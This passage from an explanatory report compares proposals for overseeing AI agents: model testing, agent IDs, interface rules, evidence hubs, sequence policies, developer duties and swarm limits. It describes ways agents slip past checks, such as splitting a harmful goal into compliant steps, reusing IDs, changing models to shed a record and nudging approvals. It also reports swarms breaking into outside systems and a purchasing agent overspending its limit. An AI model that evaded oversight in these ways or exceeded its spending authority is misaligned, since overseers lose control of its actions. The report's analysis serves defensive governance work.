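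The European Commission's answer on agents is also guidance, and the Commission calls its thinking "only preliminary". But the AI Act itself is binding, and parts of it already apply to agents. Its bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people cover agents whether or not they are high-risk, and the Commission notes that developers may need to build in safeguards to comply. Its transparency rules have applied since August 2026. The AI Office has also invited bids for technical help with testing the safety and security of agents, and this work may eventually lead to more detailed guidance.

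China has regulated AI mainly through administrative measures for particular kinds of service, including binding measures on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. An agent that writes messages to the public could come under several of these rules, which would require a label on its text but do not specify how much money it may transfer. Darapaneni and colleagues report that China's safety framework had not led to a binding instrument for agents by October 2026. They expect one because Chinese regulators have written rules for each earlier generation of the technology when it arrived.

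## Proposals for overseeing models, agents, actions, companies and collectives

Existing laws mostly do not specify what an agent may decide or how much it may spend. Researchers, companies and commentators have proposed ways to fill this gap. They disagree mainly about whether oversight should apply to the model before release, each agent, each consequential action, the company behind the technology, or groups of agents as a whole.

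### Models: one correction for every copy

The main attraction of overseeing models is still that one correction reaches every copy. Suppose agents running on one model carry out a million tasks a day, and one task in 100,000 ends in an unwanted payment. That makes ten unwanted payments a day, spread across firms that mostly never hear of one another. If retraining the model halves the rate, it does so for every firm, including those that never noticed the problem.

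OpenAI still organises its oversight around the model. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) follows a model from research to use by OpenAI staff and then to release, with different safeguards at each stage. During research the model stays in a sandbox. Once staff start using it, the company tests whether it behaves as intended and monitors it closely. After release, the safeguards also have to deal with misuse by outsiders. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) reports that training takes place offline and that OpenAI can stop a research job's output within 35 seconds of an order. That delay allows much more to happen in a swarm, because at 40 tokens a second one agent would write 1,400 tokens in that time and 10,000 agents would write 14 million.

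OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, proposes requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a safety case, a full, evidence-based argument about the risks, like those used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI calls that standard aspirational because each new level of capability brings behaviour that is hard to foresee.

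Testing a model cannot settle what an agent built on it will do. Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy (2026), in *Runtime Governance for AI Agents*, point out that an agent chooses its tools and steps as it goes and may take a different route each time, so there is no single behaviour to verify in advance. Rare faults are also hard to find. If a fault occurs with probability *p*, *n* independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. If a fault occurs in one task in 100,000, a developer who runs 10,000 tests has about a 90 percent chance of missing it, and would need about 300,000 tests for a 95 percent chance of seeing it at least once. OpenAI acknowledged in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks had exposed failures that the company's existing tests missed.

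OpenAI responded by building new tests from those failures and monitoring whole runs, which is reasonable but moves oversight from the model towards the agent. A better argument for testing models is that it leaves fewer failures for other checks to catch. If a model attempts a forbidden payment in one task in 1,000, and a later check misses one attempt in 100, a forbidden payment goes through in one task in 100,000. Making either the model or the check ten times more reliable would reduce that rate equally, provided the check doesn't tend to miss the cases the model still gets wrong.

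### Agents: identifiers and registers

Two agents on the same model can have different owners, instructions and permissions. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) therefore proposes an ID for each "instance" of an AI system, which in the simplest case is one user's chat session. The paper compares this ID to an aircraft's tail number, which distinguishes one Boeing 747 from another and can be used to look up its maintenance and incident history. An agent's ID would contain a unique string and information such as the deployer's name and any past incidents.

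The ID could also link an agent to the one that created it. Suppose someone tells an agent to make scam phone calls, and it creates sub-agents with several different deployers to do the calling. If the telephone company stores each sub-agent's ID with the record of the call, and each ID links to the original agent, investigators can trace the calls to one user. They might be able to do this from internet addresses alone, as Chan, Kolt and colleagues concede, but it would probably take longer.

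An attacker could alter an agent's ID in transit, forge one in a trusted deployer's name, or attach a genuine ID to a different agent. Encrypted connections protect against tampering, and digital signatures protect against forgery. Stopping the reuse of a genuine ID is harder and requires a cryptographic link between the ID and the outputs of the agent it belongs to.

*Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) proposes adding a link to a person or company that can answer for the agent. A trusted intermediary could keep the name private and release it only when necessary, for instance for legal action. Certificates attached to the agent's ID could state which tools the agent can use and how much it may do without a person's approval.

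A small register of this kind already exists for AI systems that contribute to scientific papers. *AICID* (2026) describes a prototype in which each record lists the agent's name and type, its base model and version, and the human operator. The model field will be awkward for agents like Dots, which can switch models partway through a task. Under the scheme that Chan, Kolt and colleagues outline, the part of the ID that names the system changes whenever the underlying model does. A register would have to link the old and new IDs, or an agent could escape a bad record by changing models.

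Governments could start by overseeing AI systems' financial transactions. Chan, Kolt and colleagues suggest that financial institutions could request an ID from any AI system that makes a large transaction.

People with the most to hide have the most reason to avoid an agent ID system, and they can run their own agents without IDs or borrow someone else's. Honest users give up some privacy, because anyone who records an agent's ID across several services can learn a lot about its owner. Certificates can also mislead. Chan, Wei and colleagues give the example of TRUSTe, which certified websites' privacy policies, often without checking them. Research published in 2009 found that the certified sites were significantly less trustworthy than sites without a certificate.

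The reply is that services that agents use can require IDs. A telephone company could refuse a line to an agent without an ID, and a payment company could limit the number of transactions such an agent makes. Chan, Kolt and colleagues recommend limited experiments in which agents without IDs keep some access. They also want a simple way for people who run their own agents to get IDs, much as Let's Encrypt automated security certificates for websites. But a service can only require an ID from an agent if it recognises that the user is an agent, and the old tests for telling software from people have become unreliable.

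### Agents: required features of the interface

IDs mainly help people other than the agent's user. Feng, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance*, propose rules about what the user can see and do. They examined 22 agent systems and identified six features that a law could require. Several countries already have a similar rule for marketing emails, which must contain an unsubscribe button.

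| Feature | What the user gets | Weak point |
|---|---|---|
| Visible plans and actions | A record of each step | The stated reasoning may not be the real reason |
| Pause and takeover | A way to stop the agent or do the task oneself | Some actions may already be under way |
| Watch mode | Direct supervision on sensitive sites, where the agent also records less | People stop paying attention |
| Custom rules | Limits, and conditions for asking approval | Rules can be ambiguous, and agents may nudge users to approve |
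| Editable memory | A way to correct or delete the agent's notes | Companies can bury the option in a menu |
| Visible sandbox | Signs of whether the agent's confinement still holds | A poor measure can make a broken sandbox look sound |

Companies already have commercial reasons to provide some of these features. Many agents display their plans because users like to follow them, but few show the condition of the sandbox, so Feng and colleagues would regulate that feature sooner. They argue that even popular features may need legal protection, because a company might otherwise remove them for convenience or under market pressure.

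An evaluator can check compliance with a rule like this by using the product and seeing whether the pause button works, but it is much harder to tell whether the rule protects anyone. An approval box that people click without reading satisfies the law without preventing harm, so Feng and colleagues also want tests of how such features affect users. Interface rules are least useful when two agents deal with each other, because nobody may be looking at either screen.

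### Actions: evidence at the moment it matters

*Governing Actions, Not Agents* (Salfeld-Nebgen, 2026) proposes that agents be free to plan as they like but have no power to carry out certain irreversible actions by themselves. Similarly, a doctor needs a valid licence to prescribe a controlled drug, though hospitals do not supervise the doctor's thoughts.

Suppose a medical agent decides that a patient needs a controlled drug. It reports this to a central hub, which returns a random identifier for the request and a list of the evidence required. The agent then collects signed statements from the patient record system, a drug interaction service and the licence register. Each statement includes the identifier and an expiry time, so the agent can't reuse evidence from another prescription. The hub checks the signatures and applies a fixed rule. In Salfeld-Nebgen's example, the patient must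 be at least 18, the interaction check must be clear and the licence must cover that class of drug. If anything is missing, the hub rejects the request. Otherwise it issues the prescription, or gives the agent permission for that one act, and adds the decision to a log that reveals any later tampering.

The hub improves on ordinary monitoring by checking facts outside the agent's harness. A monitor can show that an agent called the prescribing tool with plausible inputs, but not whether the licence expired yesterday.

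Salfeld-Nebgen has built only a proof of concept, and the method depends heavily on its sources. Each of the three sources confirms a different fact, so having three doesn't make any one check more reliable. If the licence register wrongly confirms 1 percent of invalid licences, 1 percent of requests with an invalid licence will pass the licence check, however good the other two sources are. Collecting evidence also takes time, so the method suits a few serious actions better than thousands of routine ones, and somebody has to decide in advance which actions are serious.

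Salfeld-Nebgen concedes a more basic problem, which is that an agent can break a harmful goal into steps that each pass the checks. It can also request a properly documented action for the wrong reason, just as a doctor can write a valid prescription for an illegitimate purpose. The suggested remedy is to have a person review new or unusual patterns. Kaptein and colleagues propose catching some of those patterns automatically.

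### Why two permitted steps can make a forbidden sequence

Suppose the supplier's invoice agent may read customers' bank details, because it pays refunds, and may send emails outside the company. Nothing leaks if it sends an email before reading the details, but if it reads them first, the email may contain them. Ordinary access control allows both sequences because it checks each step without considering what the agent did earlier. To remove the danger, the supplier would have to take away one of the permissions, but the agent needs both for its job.

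Kaptein and colleagues instead write a policy as a function

*π*(*A*, *P*, *s*, *Σ*) → [0, 1]

where *A* is the agent, *P* the steps it has taken so far, *s* the step it proposes and *Σ* a shared record of what the organisation's other agents have done. The result is meant to be the probability that the proposed step breaks the policy. One of their example policies gives each kind of data a sensitivity rating and scores any outgoing message by the most sensitive data the agent has read so far, as a share of the maximum. If bank details rate 8 out of 10, an email scores 0 before the agent reads them and 0.8 afterwards. Depending on the score, the system sends the email, pauses for a person's approval or blocks it. It doesn't have to reread the whole history, only to remember the highest rating.

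The shared record matters when two agents are involved. At a bank, an agent that advises on a merger must not pass what it knows to an agent that trades shares. If the advising agent delegates a task to the trading agent, each may stay within its own permissions even though together they break the rule.

The price of this is false alarms. The highest rating never falls during a task, so an agent that reads bank details at the start gets 0.8 on every later email, even one that only thanks a customer for writing. Scores also accumulate across policies. The combined score is

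*v* = 1 − (1 − *π*₁)(1 − *π*₂) … (1 − *πₘ*)

and if twenty policies each return 0.05, *v* is 0.64. The system might then block a step that none of the policies would have blocked alone. If it asks for approval instead, staff may receive more requests than they can read, and begin to approve them automatically.

Kaptein and colleagues recommend running a new policy for a while without enforcing it, to see what it would have stopped. This should remove the worst false alarms. But they report no experiments, and they acknowledge that the scores in the existing software are ratings of seriousness, not measured probabilities. Kaptein and Khan work at Kyvvu, the company that develops the software. The example of the bank details is convincing without any data, but how often such a system would interrupt useful work is still unknown.

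### Companies: duties that follow the developer

All these checks apply to one product or action at a time, while a rule for companies can cover everything a developer builds. In 2025 Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed "entity-based" regulation, which would base a developer's duties on features of the developer itself, such as its spending on AI research, instead of on the computation used to train a particular model.

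Suppose a law covered every company that spent more than $1 billion a year on AI research. A developer that trained five models with 5 × 10²⁵ operations each would have no model above California's threshold, but the spending test would cover the company and all five models, including any used only by its own staff. A regulator could examine how the company decides on releases and what it does when customers report a fault, without first classifying each product. More efficient training would not take the company outside the law unless its total AI research spending also fell below $1 billion.

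But a harmful agent can come from a small firm, or from someone at home who has modified an open-weight model. Chan, Wei and colleagues similarly argue that certifying companies could be ineffective if large numbers of users modify and run their own agents. A good harness is cheap compared with a leading model, so a spending test would miss many of the people who build harnesses.

Legislators could address this by giving duties to other companies according to their role. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, inference providers, deployers and users to secure the systems they control. A small firm's agent usually runs on a model that another company hosts, so the host would have duties even if the firm spent too little to meet the spending test. OpenAI has an interest in this arrangement, because its customers and companies that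 host rival models would share the burden. In practice, the proposal would still leave out agents on private machines, where a duty on the user would be very hard to enforce. Entity-based regulation makes most sense as a way to watch the few developers that can create new dangers, with other rules for everyday harm.

### Collectives: a limit on numbers or rules for a market

Bariach and Law (2026), in *When AIs Become Unruly Swarms*, argue that making each model behave well is not enough once agents work together. Tom Davenport, who has co-written a book on agents and does not oppose them in general, wants governments to outlaw large swarms (*It's the Agents, Stupid!*, 2026). He thinks a person needs to follow what agents do, and can do so only with a small group, "perhaps fewer than ten". He cites several incidents in 2026 in which groups of agents broke into outside systems, and suspects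 that the potential for trouble rises with the number of agents.

Arithmetic supports his argument. Ten agents can form 45 pairs, while 10,000 can form about 50 million. The agents that worked on Navier–Stokes sent 2.7 million messages. If each was 75 words long, a person reading 250 words a minute would need 13,500 hours to read them all, or nearly seven years of full-time work.

Yet nobody had to read those messages to know that the proof was correct, because a computer could check it. Davenport calls the result impressive, but his ban would have prevented it. A limit on the number of agents would also be easy to evade, since a developer can give one agent the work of twenty or divide a swarm among nominally separate projects. Davenport's best reply is that a correct result doesn't reveal what the agents did to reach it, and he doesn't trust other agents to do the monitoring. That justifies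 a narrower rule than his. Legislators could limit the size of swarms that can change things outside a sandbox, and exempt those that can only calculate, read stored material and write to one another.

A limit of ten agents per owner would not affect a market in which a million people have one agent each. In *Who governs the swarm?*, Baronchelli (2026) expects a few platforms to control their own agents tightly while nobody can settle disputes between platforms. He prefers an arrangement like existing markets, in which different institutions hold different powers. For example, a stock exchange can halt trading and a court can order compensation. His test is whether someone harmed by an outcome that many agents produced can reach anybody with the authority to put it right.

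Market rules can also work without anyone inspecting the agents. An airline flooded with requests from customers' agents could charge a £5 deposit, refundable if the request succeeds. An agent with a 5 percent chance of saving a £50 credit would expect to gain £2.50 and lose £4.75, so it should not ask, though an agent with an even chance still should.

Chan, Wei and colleagues propose "agent channels", which are separate routes for agents into a service such as a shop or a bank. If harmful instructions spread from agent to agent, the operator could close the agents' channel and leave the human one open. The channel could also have special rules, such as rules for reversing mistaken orders. These benefits depend on agents using the channel, and in 2025 their main reason to do so was that they had trouble with websites made for people. That reason is weakening as agents get better at using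 a browser, so an operator may have to offer lower prices or faster service instead.

### An unauthorised purchase

Suppose the supplier also has a purchasing agent, which keeps cartons in stock and may spend £500 a week. A wholesaler's sales agent offers a bulk discount, and the purchasing agent orders £9,000 worth. In a second version, it places eighteen orders of £500 in one afternoon. Nobody has attacked either system, and both agents were working on the tasks their firms had given them.

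| Check | One order of £9,000 | Eighteen orders of £500 |
|---|---|---|
| Model test before release | Less likely, but still possible | Less likely, but still possible |
| Agent ID that states the limit | The wholesaler can refuse | The wholesaler can refuse if it adds up the orders |
| Evidence of the remaining budget | Blocked | Blocked after the first, if the accounts are up to date |
| Policy on the whole sequence | Blocked | Blocked after the first |
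| Duties on large developers | Not stopped | Not stopped |
| Ban on large swarms | No effect | No effect |
| Market rule allowing cancellation | Reversible | Reversible |

A developer could test how often its model exceeds a budget when offered a discount, and correcting the model would help every firm whose purchasing agent uses it. But the developer could not test this supplier's limit, which exists only in the supplier's records. Even a corrected model would probably overspend occasionally.

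An ID would let the wholesaler trace the order to the company behind it, which would help in a dispute afterwards. It would prevent the purchase only if it included a certificate of the £500 limit and the sales agent checked it. A wholesaler has little reason to look for grounds to refuse a £9,000 sale unless it would have to take the cartons back after ignoring the limit. The supplier could also use an interface rule requiring a person's approval above £500, but that would catch only the single large order.

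The check on evidence works well if it comes at the right moment. Software can form binding contracts in much of the United States, so a check on the payment alone could come after the supplier was owed the money. The hub therefore has to control the order itself. The evidence must also be fresh, as the eighteen small orders show. If the accounts system updates only overnight, it will report £500 remaining each time, and all eighteen orders will pass. A policy on the sequence of orders would keep its own running total and stop the second one.

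Neither check shows the supplier what happened on the wholesaler's side. If the sales agent misdescribed the discount, the evidence is in the wholesaler's logs. Kaptein and colleagues designed their shared record for a single organisation and leave open how several firms could share information and divide liability.

A law for companies that spend a billion dollars on research would cover the model's developer but not the supplier or the wholesaler. The developer might have to collect complaints and act on them. That would not recover the £9,000, but if 300 customers reported the same weakness for discounts, the developer would have good reason to retrain the model. The role-based version would also cover the supplier, which as the deployer would have to secure its own system. That ought to include giving the agent a payment account that can't spend more than the weekly limit.

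Davenport's ban would not apply to two agents. A marketplace that let either side cancel an order between agents within 24 hours would solve the problem, unless the wholesaler had already cut the cartons to size. Suppose the sales agent had learned from experience that discounts make purchasing agents overspend. The marketplace might notice this when neither firm could, because it would see hundreds of strange orders rather than the single one each customer sees.

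The checks also differ in how much they depend on other parties' cooperation. Chan, Wei and colleagues note that agent IDs help only if other parties recognise them, while a layer that lets someone review and reject an agent's actions is useful even if few others have such a layer. The supplier could add a spending check to its purchasing agent now, without waiting for anyone else. An ID with a spending limit would protect the supplier only once its wholesalers had agreed to read such IDs, and a right to cancel would need a marketplace or a legislature to establish it.
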